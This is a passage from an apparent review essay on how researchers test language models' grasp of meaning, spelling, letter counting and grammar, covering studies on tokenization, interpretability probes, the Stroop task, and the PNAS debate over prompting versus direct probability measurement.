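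In April 2023 Riccardi and Desai gave the rating task to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. They counted a rating as a failure if it had less than a 5% probability of coming from the range of human ratings for that phrase. All three models rated most phrases 2 or 3, while people's ratings clustered towards the two ends of the scale.

The scale itself might have caused the trouble, since language models often make mistakes with numbers. So Riccardi and Desai ran the test again with two possible answers, "makes sense" and "nonsense". They scored this version with d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two kinds of item regardless of any general preference for one answer:

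d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of meaningful phrases the model accepts, F is the proportion of nonsense phrases it accepts, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model performs at chance. Accepting 90% of the meaningful phrases and 10% of the nonsense phrases gives a d′ of about 2.6.

| Model, April 2023 | Failed ratings, all phrases | Failed ratings, clearest phrases | d′ with two answers, all phrases | d′ with two answers, clearest phrases |
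|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 42.7% | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.3% | 62.4% | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 23.2% | 1.79 | 2.58 |

GPT-4 gave an abnormal rating to nearly a quarter of the 868 clearest phrases, the ones on which people agreed most. But it was good at telling meaningful phrases from meaningless ones when it had only two answers to choose from, so much of its trouble was apparently with the rating scale. Bard and GPT-3.5 did badly in both formats, so the scale can't fully explain their errors.

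Riccardi and Desai conclude that GPT-4 was still significantly worse than people on the two-answer version. Their test compared the number of phrases GPT-4 accepted with the number that people had, on average, rated as meaningful. This measures how readily GPT-4 answers "makes sense", and a model could accept the right number of phrases but choose all the wrong ones. They also had no two-answer judgements from people, so a typical person's d′ on this version is unknown.

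A later run used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, according to the University of South Carolina's *A penny for your bots* (2024). In an article that the Sun Journal republished, Desai reported that switching to two answers helped again. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best, but Desai puts them well below people. Every model in this run rated "cake apple" higher than 95% of people would, although GPT-4 and Bard had rated it normally in 2023. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

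The models' most common error was to judge nonsense phrases meaningful. Desai grants that a beach covered in balls could be called a "ball beach", and says that the models were in a way "too creative". Riccardi gives the example of "meat kangaroo", which a model accepts because kangaroos have meat. Someone who makes this mistake knows what meat and kangaroos are, but has missed that the question was about phrases people actually use or would recognise as a single concept. Desai acknowledges that the task has no objectively right answers.

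Memorized phrases could also have helped the models. Reversing a phrase changes how common the phrase is, but not how common each word is, and "beach ball" is far more common in print than "ball beach". A model could pass many items just by preferring the familiar order. That makes a high score weaker evidence of understanding. It also makes the low scores harder to attribute to missing knowledge, because models trained to predict text are good at learning which phrases are common.

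### Does a deeper ability require the shallower one?

For people who read print, there is a good case that it does. In 1986 Gough and Tunmer proposed the "simple view of reading", which they wrote as

R = D × C

R is reading comprehension, D is decoding (turning print into words), and C is general language comprehension, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Because R is the product of D and C, a child who can't decode at all understands nothing on the page, however well they follow speech.

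Dyslexia shows that comprehension depends only partly on decoding. People with dyslexia have trouble decoding, but many understand a text well when someone reads it to them. Some adults with dyslexia still have trouble reading made-up words but understand what they read, especially with extra time. Some children have the opposite profile, known as hyperlexia, and read words aloud accurately with little idea of what the text means. A language model receives tokens rather than letters, so there is no reason to expect its comprehension to depend on spelling the way a beginning reader's does.

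Researchers use the prerequisite assumption in both directions. Some infer failure at a higher level from failure at a lower one. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* asked three models whether each of 40 sentences was grammatically correct, ten times per sentence, and concluded that larger models "still do not comprehend language on a par with humans". Other researchers infer success at a lower level from success at a higher one. *Establishing vocabulary tests as a benchmark for evaluating large language models* suggests that hardly anyone gives models vocabulary tests any more because everyone assumes they would make no mistakes.

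Testing the assumption requires scores at several levels from the same models. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) reports some for 23 fairly small open models, tested without worked examples. Its lexical score comes from WiC alone and its grammatical score from BLiMP alone. Its semantic score averages two tasks on whether one sentence follows from another and one on whether two questions mean the same thing. One of these three tasks has three possible answers and the others have two, so random guessing would score about 0.44.

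| Model | Lexical | Grammatical | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

OLMo-2 7B's lexical score is a null result. On the standard WiC validation set of 638 items, a score of 0.52 means 334 correct answers, 15 more than guessing would produce on average. Chance often produces a difference that large. The same model scored 0.72 on the semantic tasks, so it would be wrong to conclude from the lexical score alone that it can't handle sentence meaning, at least by the standard of these benchmarks.

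It would be odd, though, if a model could tell that two questions mean the same thing without having learned what their words mean. OLMo-2 7B has probably learned the words, and WiC failed to detect it. The Qwen2.5 results also suggest that WiC can miss this knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter model scored near chance while the 3-billion one scored 0.63, yet the larger model probably hasn't learned fewer word senses. GPT-3 also failed WiC until it was given better prompts. The table therefore shows that a null result on a test labelled "lexical" can be a poor guide to whether a model understands word meaning or sentence meaning. It doesn't refute the idea that sentence meaning depends on word meaning.

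The semantic scores have weaknesses too. Overlapping words can reveal whether one sentence follows from another, as BERT's failures showed. Scores also differ widely between tasks, which is lost in the average. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70 on one of the tasks about whether a sentence follows, but 0.41 on the question pairs, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it favoured one answer. OLMo-2 7B scored 0.71, 0.59 and 0.86 on the three tasks, so its result doesn't depend on any single task.

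In *Saying, Not Knowing* (October 2026), Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak separate word forms from word meanings by damaging models. They tested versions of 27 small open models compressed by quantization, which stores each of a model's internal numbers with less precision, going from 16 bits down to about 2.6 in the most extreme versions. For each of 429 rare English words, one task was to write three sentences on a given topic that included the word, and the other was to define the word in one sentence.

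In most models with fewer than two billion parameters, extreme compression damaged the definitions much more than the sentences. Granite-4.0-H-1B included the word in its sentence 91% of the time before compression and 89% after, while its correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. Before compression, it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it said that "dirge" wasn't a recognised English word, but still wrote a fluent sentence about people who decided "to take a dirge through Europe". Most models above about three billion parameters kept nearly all their correct definitions, though three compressed models stopped producing anything usable.

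Compression might hurt definitions more because defining a word is harder than including it. To check this, Singh and colleagues also had some of the models define 100 common words. A typical word in the common set occurs about once in 11,000 words of English, compared with once in 4.6 million for the rare set. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 44% of its correct definitions of rare words but only 12% of those of common words, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Among the rare words it had defined correctly before compression, it lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. The damage therefore depends on the word as well as the task.

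The sentence task is very easy to pass, because the prompt supplies the word and the model only has to copy it. Singh and colleagues didn't score whether the sentence made sense, so the one about a dirge through Europe counts as a success. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer understanding from fluent use of a word. It is consistent with the prerequisite assumption, which allows a model to lose the deeper ability and keep the shallow one, as these models did.

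Evidence against this ordering would be a model doing better on the deeper test than on the shallower one, and the same study contains a small example. Before any compression, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly defined 87% of the rare words but included them in its sentences only 78% of the time. It could obviously write the words. More likely, it had trouble fitting an unusual word into three sentences about a topic chosen without regard to that word, an auxiliary demand that the definition task doesn't make.

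## Failures with letters and counting

A language model's tokenizer turns "strawberry" into tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so a model asked how many r's the word contains doesn't receive its letters. To answer correctly, the model must have learned that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two. It then has to add these counts and make "3" the most probable next token.

A wrong count of the letters in "strawberry" could mean that the model hasn't learned which letters its tokens contain, that it has learned them but doesn't count them, or that it computes the total but a later part of the network overrides it. None of these explanations involves what the word means.

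Developers accept the problem because using tokens reduces computation. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-4o needs six predictions to write "The capital of Spain is Madrid" but would need 25 if it produced one letter at a time.

### Letters that a model knows but doesn't use

Models do learn a good deal about the letters in their tokens. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained linear diagnostic classifiers on activations from 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The activations were for a word in a sentence unrelated to spelling, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' In all 16 models, the classifiers predicted the word's first, last and most frequent letters better than a baseline that used simple facts such as the word's length. About 70% of that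 advantage was already present in the token embedding, the list of values that represents a token before the network processes it.

A model can spell a word correctly and still answer questions about its letters badly. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, found that Google's Gemma 2 9B could spell 97.4% of 814 English words that are each a single token. But when asked whether a word contained a particular letter, the model often answered yes for letters that weren't there. For some letters, these wrong yes answers outnumbered the correct ones by more than ten to one.

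That ratio may make the model's performance sound worse than it is, because it depends partly on how rare the letter is. Suppose a letter occurs in only 1% of the words, and the model finds it every time but also reports it in 10% of the words that lack it. The model would be right about 90% of the words and still produce nearly ten false alarms for each correct detection. So the ratio doesn't show how far detection lags behind spelling.

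In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 8B made a stranger mistake when asked whether "hello" contains an a. It said yes before checking the letters, then listed them correctly as h, e, l, l and o, and concluded that the a was the fifth letter.

Models do better when the word is written as separate letters. Xiong and colleagues found that this raised the probability of a correct first token in the answer by a median of 143% across 1,000 words. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples, also helps. Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. After they fine-tuned it on other words labelled with their number of r's, its error rate on the original words fell to 0.74%.

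Although the model was fine-tuned only on counting r's, its error rate for counting m's also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%. Examples about r can't teach a model how many m's a token contains, so GPT-4o probably already had this information and failed to use it. Its counting of a's barely improved, and it is unclear why.

### How much of the trouble comes from tokens

If tokens cause the errors, the way a tokenizer splits a word should affect how often models miscount its letters. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, using strings of 4 to 10 characters and asking for only a number in reply. The models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time on average, with scores from 61.9% for Llama 3.3 70B to 89.5% for GPT-4o. They did much worse at finding positions, correctly locating a letter's first occurrence 43.6%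 of the time and its last 32.4%.

Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of the strings. For letter counting, the average correlation was −0.307 with the true count, −0.209 with the string's length and only −0.048 with its number of tokens. Models tended to make more mistakes when the letter occurred more times, and the number of tokens hardly mattered.

This doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause. All seven models received tokens, so the study couldn't compare them with models that receive letters. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how much spelling a tokenizer hides, because a six-letter word split into six tokens has a separate token for each letter. GPT-4o did get worse at finding a letter's position as the token containing it got longer, with correlations of about −0.25.

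Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *SyntaxBench*. They asked models to count the characters in a string. Without written reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. But words with more tokens are usually longer, so length could explain much of the drop.

The comparison between English words and random strings of the same lengths is more informative. The tokenizers averaged about 3.2 characters per token for English but only 1.9 for random strings, because they have few ready-made tokens for such sequences. Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference between the two, and random strings were easier in 23 of them. When the two differed, the shorter tokens, which make individual letters more visible to the model, usually helped more than familiarity with the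 words.

A more direct test is to give a model the individual letters. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports scores for models that read text as bytes, with each English letter as a separate byte. These models inserted a letter into a word correctly over 99% of the time, compared with 17% to 32% for models that apparently read tokens. The token models spelled at least 99% of random strings correctly but only 52% to 82% of real words, which fits Larni and colleagues' explanation.

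Models that process individual letters can still fail to count them, though. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that its developers converted from tokens to bytes. The model got better at editing letters but remained weak at counting them and finding their positions. Tokenization therefore seems to explain most of the failures to spell and edit, but only some of the failures to count.

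### A count that doesn't reach the answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside the models for the rest of the explanation. They gave 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3. The result was close to null, with the base models scoring near the 33% expected from guessing and most of the chat versions around 40%. Base Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

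Yet a diagnostic classifier could read the correct count from the activations at the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers. It worked on words it hadn't seen in training, and even when the model's answer was wrong. Datta and colleagues then tracked how the probability of each possible answer changed from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5 3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30%. They conclude that the last layers suppress the correct count in favour of a simple fallback.

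A classifier might do well here even if the model hasn't counted anything. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so the classifier could partly guess the count from the word's length. To check for such shortcuts, Acharya and colleagues compared their letter-count classifiers with a baseline that used only simple facts about the word. The classifiers beat the baseline in only 2 of 16 models at first, but in 14 of 16 after the researchers redesigned the test so that those facts gave no clue to the answer. The models do seem to hold some information about letter counts, but Datta and colleagues' 80% may overstate how much.

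The two studies also differ on whether size helps. Datta and colleagues saw the same suppression in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as in models with 2 to 3 billion. Acharya and colleagues compared how well they could read a word's last letter at the word itself and at the point where the model answers. The letter was easier to read at the word in Qwen3 0.6B, but at the answer point in Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Larger models may be better at carrying spelling information to the point where they answer, even if some still miscount.

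Counting whole words avoids the problem of hidden letters. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, wrote "apple" ten times in a row, with one token per word, and asked five small models how many there were. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B always answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B always answered 14. Two of these three models answered correctly when the words were separated by commas.

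Venkatesh traced each wrong answer to a particular block near the end of the network, and switching that block off changed the answer. A classifier could still predict the true count from the failing models' activations, but a higher count also meant a longer prompt, so the classifier may have been detecting length instead. The two larger Qwen models counted ten apples correctly, but when a banana replaced one of the apples, they answered 10 and 8 instead of 9.

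*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven larger models on counting lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common words, and others contained random strings that took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The extra tokens didn't make these lists harder to count, although the random strings may have been easier to tell apart.

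In one comparison, Qwen2.5 32B correctly counted every list of 10 items but only 5% of lists of 11, because it tended to answer with a nearby even number. When a model miscounted a list of common words, a classifier could still recover the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Ait Hou and colleagues also adjusted a late block of the network, which corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models. The same method corrected only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which also tended to answer with even numbers, so two models can apparently make the same mistake for different reasons.

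If a late part of the network overrides a correct count, the wrong answer is a failure of performance and doesn't even show that the model can't count. Similarly, a model that favours one answer whatever the question could fail a test of meaning even if it has worked out what the sentence means.

### Counting inside an analogy test

A test of another ability can also require counting. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models, now several generations old, did worse on letter-string analogies when they shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues attributed the drop to the counting these problems required.

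A solver might be given an alphabet that begins x, l, k, w, b, f, z, t and asked what "w b f" becomes if "x l k" becomes "x l b". Finding the rule, which is that the last letter moves forward two places, tests analogy. The solver then has to locate f in the list and move two places to t, giving "w b t". A mistake in this second step leads to a wrong answer even if the solver has found the rule.

Putting spaces between the letters stops the tokenizer from merging them, so tokenization can't explain a failure on this version. But the models in Ait Hou and colleagues' study miscounted items that tokenization didn't hide, and those in Uzan and Pinter's study did even worse on positions than on counts. These results make Webb and colleagues' explanation plausible.

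A later experiment suggests that doing two tasks at once can itself reduce a model's performance. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 counted items while following a chain of pointers. It followed the chain correctly every time but could count only 62 to 64 items, about two-thirds as many as when counting was its only task. Adding the same amount of text without a second task made no difference. So a model that can find a rule and can count positions might still fail a puzzle that requires both.

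To find out which demand caused a failure, a tester could ask the model separately which letter comes two places after f in the shuffled alphabet. If it can't answer, its failure on the puzzle is weak evidence that it missed the rule. A correct answer makes counting a less convincing explanation for the failure. The tester could also let the model use a Python interpreter to count, as long as the model still has to find the rule itself.

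### The Stroop task

The shuffled alphabet also requires the solver to ignore the usual one. Psychologists test this kind of control with the Stroop task, in which people see colour words such as "RED" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the print. Patel, Wang and Fan gave the task to language models in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026).

Their main experiment used images of word lists and two older models. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, when the words and colours didn't match, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on lists of 5 words to 57% on lists of 10 and 15% on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate through 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, people stay at around 95% even in very long tests.

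In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar reports that they found only "slight" improvements over the older models, although GPT-5 made no mistakes when it wrote and ran code.

The main experiment included positive controls. In their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, Patel and colleagues say that the models read the words almost perfectly and named the colours accurately when word and colour matched. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that the models were also nearly perfect at naming the colours of strings of X's. So they could identify the colours and keep their place in a list. They failed when a word named a different colour from the one it was shown in, and they tended to give the word instead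 of the colour.

The result is an odd argument against understanding, because the word can interfere only if the model recognises it. A person who can't read English has no trouble naming the colour "RED" is printed in, and neither would a system that saw words as meaningless shapes. Recognising a word isn't the same as understanding it, so the failure isn't good evidence of understanding either. It does show that the models had trouble following an instruction that went against a strong habit. Patel also describes the task as a test of conflict resolution, not of thinking.

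*CogBattery* (2026) gives a reason to doubt Patel and colleagues' other conclusion, that transformers are fundamentally limited in resolving such conflicts. On its text version of the task, models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour matched to 55.5% when they didn't, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. But the gap was much smaller among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, and only four of those showed it. A limit common to all transformers shouldn't largely disappear in bigger ones, although long lists of coloured words may be a harder test.

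### Recent scores on letter tasks

By November 2025, leading models could answer the original question about "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that they still made mistakes on slight variations, such as a misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r. These examples came from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they don't give an error rate. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

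Larni and colleagues (October 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 2B gave a string's length correctly 69.8% of the time, and Qwen3.5 27B did so 95.8% of the time. On the four easiest tasks, which included saying whether a letter occurs in a string, models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or more in 25 of 32 results. The strongest models of late 2026 are much larger and would probably do better.

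Written reasoning usually helps, partly because a model can spell out the word and then count the written letters. The first row below comes from *One Byte, One Token* and shows the model before its conversion to bytes. The other rows come from Larni and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tasks on Chinese characters | A 27-billion-parameter model | 54.4% | 87.8% |
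| Length of English words, one token | Several open models | 97.7% | 100% |
| Length of English words, six or more tokens | Several open models | 46.2% | 75% |
| Recognising palindromes | Qwen3.6 27B | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The two word-length rows include different models in each column, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The palindrome row covers a single model, which did worse with reasoning than without it.

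In one of Larni and colleagues' tasks, models have to return the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model got 6.75% right. Most people couldn't do this by eye either, however well they understood the document.

### Why letter failures are weak evidence about meaning

A failure on a letter task can be good evidence about a model's access to form. Such a failure matters to anyone who relies on the model for spelling correction or transliteration, which Datta and colleagues think may suffer from the same weakness.

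A language model's failure to count letters is weak evidence about whether it understands meaning, because there is little reason to think that systems without an understanding of English fail such tasks more often than systems with one. A one-line computer program can count letters without error, though it understands nothing. Training GPT-4o on labelled counts removed nearly all of its errors in counting r's without teaching it what any word means.

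*One Byte, One Token* provides similar evidence. Converting its model to bytes improved the model's letter edits, while operations on whole words, such as deleting or replacing one, were almost perfect before and after. Those word operations don't require much understanding, but the results show that a model's access to letters can change while its handling of words stays the same.

Letter failures would matter more on tasks where the answer depends on spelling, such as crossword clues built on anagrams. Even there, a model could understand every word of the clue and fail only because it couldn't rearrange the letters.

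## How the way of asking can hide an ability

A tokenizer hides letters from a language model but preserves a sentence's words and their order. Grammar questions should therefore be a fairer test than spelling questions, but a model can still pass or fail on the same sentences depending on how the tester gets its answer.

### One pair of sentences, measured twice

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate this with the minimal pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". One way to test a model on it is direct probability measurement. The tester feeds in each sentence separately and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens:

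log P(s) = Σ log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here wₙ is the nth token of sentence s. The model passes if the sentence with "has" gets the higher total. Suppose that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and "have" 0.001, and gives "studied" the same probability after either verb. The grammatical sentence is then 40 times as probable as the other, so the model passes.

The other way is a metalinguistic prompt, q, which numbers the two sentences, asks which is better English, and tells the model to reply with 1 or 2. If the grammatical sentence is number 1, the model passes when

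p("1" | q) > p("2" | q)

None of the probabilities from the first formula appear in the second. The network computes a new distribution for the token that follows the question, and a high probability for "has" earlier doesn't guarantee a high probability for "1" here. The model has to interpret the question, compare the sentences by the standard it sets, and match the better one to its number. These are auxiliary demands, since a speaker can use "has" correctly without doing any of them.

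A bias towards one answer can also hide an ability. Suppose a model gives "1" a higher probability than "2" whatever the sentences are. Hu and Levy present each pair in both orders and average the results, so this model gets one order right and the other wrong. It scores exactly 50%, a null result, even if it favours "has" by 40 to 1 when it is just processing the sentences.

### What Hu and Levy found

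Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They used four tasks, with three differently worded prompts for each:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible last word, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview"
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better sentence of a minimal pair

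Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best when the prompt included an instruction. Models that scored above chance on the prompts did better when comparing two sentences than when judging one alone. Direct measurement and prompting agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word.

The word-prediction task is the clearest evidence that asking a model can hide an ability, because a model's prediction of the next word is its probability distribution. Whether probabilities are the right measure of what a model has learned about grammar could be disputed. If a prompt asking for the most likely next word gets a worse answer than the distribution gives, the model has computed the prediction but its answer doesn't reflect it.

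Hu and Levy conclude that failures on metalinguistic prompts aren't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They don't reject prompting, which lets researchers ask for things that are hard to express as a comparison of probabilities. Their prompts included no worked examples, and they didn't test chat models because OpenAI didn't release the probabilities those models assigned. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for another of its models. When a developer withholds these probabilities, outside researchers have to rely on prompting.

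### Smaller models lose more

An auxiliary task demand can be too hard for a three-year-old but easy for an adult. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

One study tested four abilities, each in a more demanding and a less demanding way. For two of them, the model either had to produce an answer freely or only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones offered (forced choice). For the other two, the study compared metalinguistic prompts with direct probability measurement.

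| Ability | More demanding version | Less demanding version | Did the gap shrink with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits in a pattern | Choose among given answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Choose between the correct and the tempting answer | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | Say which word comes next | Measure the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
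| Grammaticality | Say which sentence is more grammatical | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

For the three abilities scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds. If a model scores a on the easier version and b on the harder one,

gap = log[a / (1 − a)] − log[b / (1 − b)]

A model that scores 80% and 50% has a gap of about 1.39 in log odds, while one that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of about 0.75. For word prediction, the gap was the difference between the two log probabilities.

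Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B, an open model, on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. On both tasks, the less demanding method showed the ability earlier. In word prediction, the directly measured probability of the correct word soon levelled off at a high value, while the probability after a metalinguistic prompt kept rising. A researcher who used only the prompt would conclude that the model learned to predict these words later than it did.

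Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Guessing gets half the answers right when a model chooses between two, but almost none when it has to write the answer. So forced choice would produce a gap even in a model without the ability, and the weakest models would have the largest gaps. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing earns 50% in both versions. But on that test, the Pythia and OLMo models stayed close to chance on the prompt at every size tested, and their gaps barely changed.

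The reflective problems show another way forced choice can mislead. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer. Smaller models slightly favoured the correct one, but they gave much more probability to strange answers that were neither of these. A small model could therefore pass the forced choice without solving the problem, just because it hadn't learned to favour the tempting answer.

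The word-prediction result avoids both problems and has the strongest statistical support in the comparison of model sizes. It is a reason to distrust small models' failures on metalinguistic prompts. Many models of late 2026 are far larger than the 13 that Hu and Frank tested and, unlike those 13, have been trained to answer questions. If the trend continues at larger sizes, a plainly worded question should hide less of such a model's ability, and failing it should be stronger evidence that the ability is missing.

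### The exchange in PNAS

The dispute over how to ask became public in the journal PNAS. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatically correct in English. The 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covered eight grammatical phenomena. They asked each model about each sentence ten times, which gave 2,400 replies in total.

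The models were right 57.2% of the time, which is slightly but significantly above chance, so strictly this isn't a null result. On the ungrammatical sentences alone, though, none of the three models beat chance. They answered yes 74.7% of the time, and davinci3, a version of GPT-3, did so 89.1% of the time. A model that always answered yes would score 50% on this test. The models also changed their answers when asked the same question again. Eighty people who judged the same sentences were more consistent, and much better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones.

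Dentella and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models had failed to understand the task, partly because the models gave no warning that they couldn't complete it. This argument is weak, because a model with a poor grasp of what "grammatically correct" means could still answer yes without a warning. The researchers also complained that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language. This point is stronger, and critics can answer it only by naming a test they would accept.

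In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a partner for each of Dentella and colleagues' 80 sentences, differing only in the grammatical feature being tested. They then compared the probabilities that two versions of GPT-3 gave to the sentences in each pair. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, which nests one clause inside another. One of Dentella and colleagues' grammatical examples begins "The ancient manuscript that the grad student who the new card catalog had confused". People did badly on these sentences too, getting 47.1% correct.

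The models' probabilities also helped predict people's answers. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 between surprise and acceptance. Some of the human answers counted as errors may not have been wrong. For example, 43% of people accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical.

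Hu and colleagues then repeated the original question with the instructions people had received, which were to answer with one of two letters. Davinci3's bias towards yes disappeared, but both versions of GPT-3 still scored near chance. The newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than people when scored against Dentella and colleagues' own labels. So measuring probabilities revealed the older models' ability, but changing the prompt did not.

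In the same issue of PNAS, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people had judged sentences one at a time, while the models only had to rank two. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. They found that the best possible cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct reply because it contained the right letter.

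In a longer reply, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, the same three researchers, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), add that their opponents had attacked a claim the three never made. They had said only that the tested models were worse than people at recognising the limits of grammar in this task, not that language models are bad at language in general. They suggest that GPT-4 may have done well because their sentences were already online when it was tested.

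Their 2023 paper went further at one point, saying the most straightforward explanation of the results was that the tested models "have learned neither the relevant rules of grammar" nor what the words mean. The minimal pairs are good evidence against the part about grammar, but they don't affect the narrower claim that these models judged sentences less accurately and less consistently than people.

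Whether the complaint about double standards holds depends on what the comparison is for. A researcher who wants to know whether a model judges sentences the way a person does should give both the same task. But if the question is whether the model has learned that "every child" takes "has", it makes sense to choose the task with the fewest other demands, even if it can't be given to people. Success on that task doesn't justify the phrase "human-like", which Hu and colleagues used in their conclusion.

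### What sentence probabilities can and can't show

The failed search for a cut-off still looks awkward for anyone who uses probabilities to measure grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that it is exactly what one should expect. In their account, a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to want to convey its message, m, and on whether they put it into words grammatically, g:

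P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

The sum runs over all messages and over both values of g, grammatical and ungrammatical. Assume that people rarely make grammatical errors, and call the probability of an error ε. The log probability of a grammatical sentence s is then roughly that of its message. Its ungrammatical partner s′ has nearly the same message but pays a penalty for the error:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

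log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

A is roughly constant across minimal pairs, and reflects how many different errors a speaker could have made and how common the neighbouring messages are. A minimal pair can isolate grammar because subtracting the second line from the first cancels log P(m) and leaves only the penalty for the error.

When two sentences are unrelated, the difference in how probable their messages are doesn't cancel out. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". Suppose the error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, but the message about "he" is a million times more common. The ungrammatical sentence is then 1,000 times more probable, even in a model that has learned the rule.

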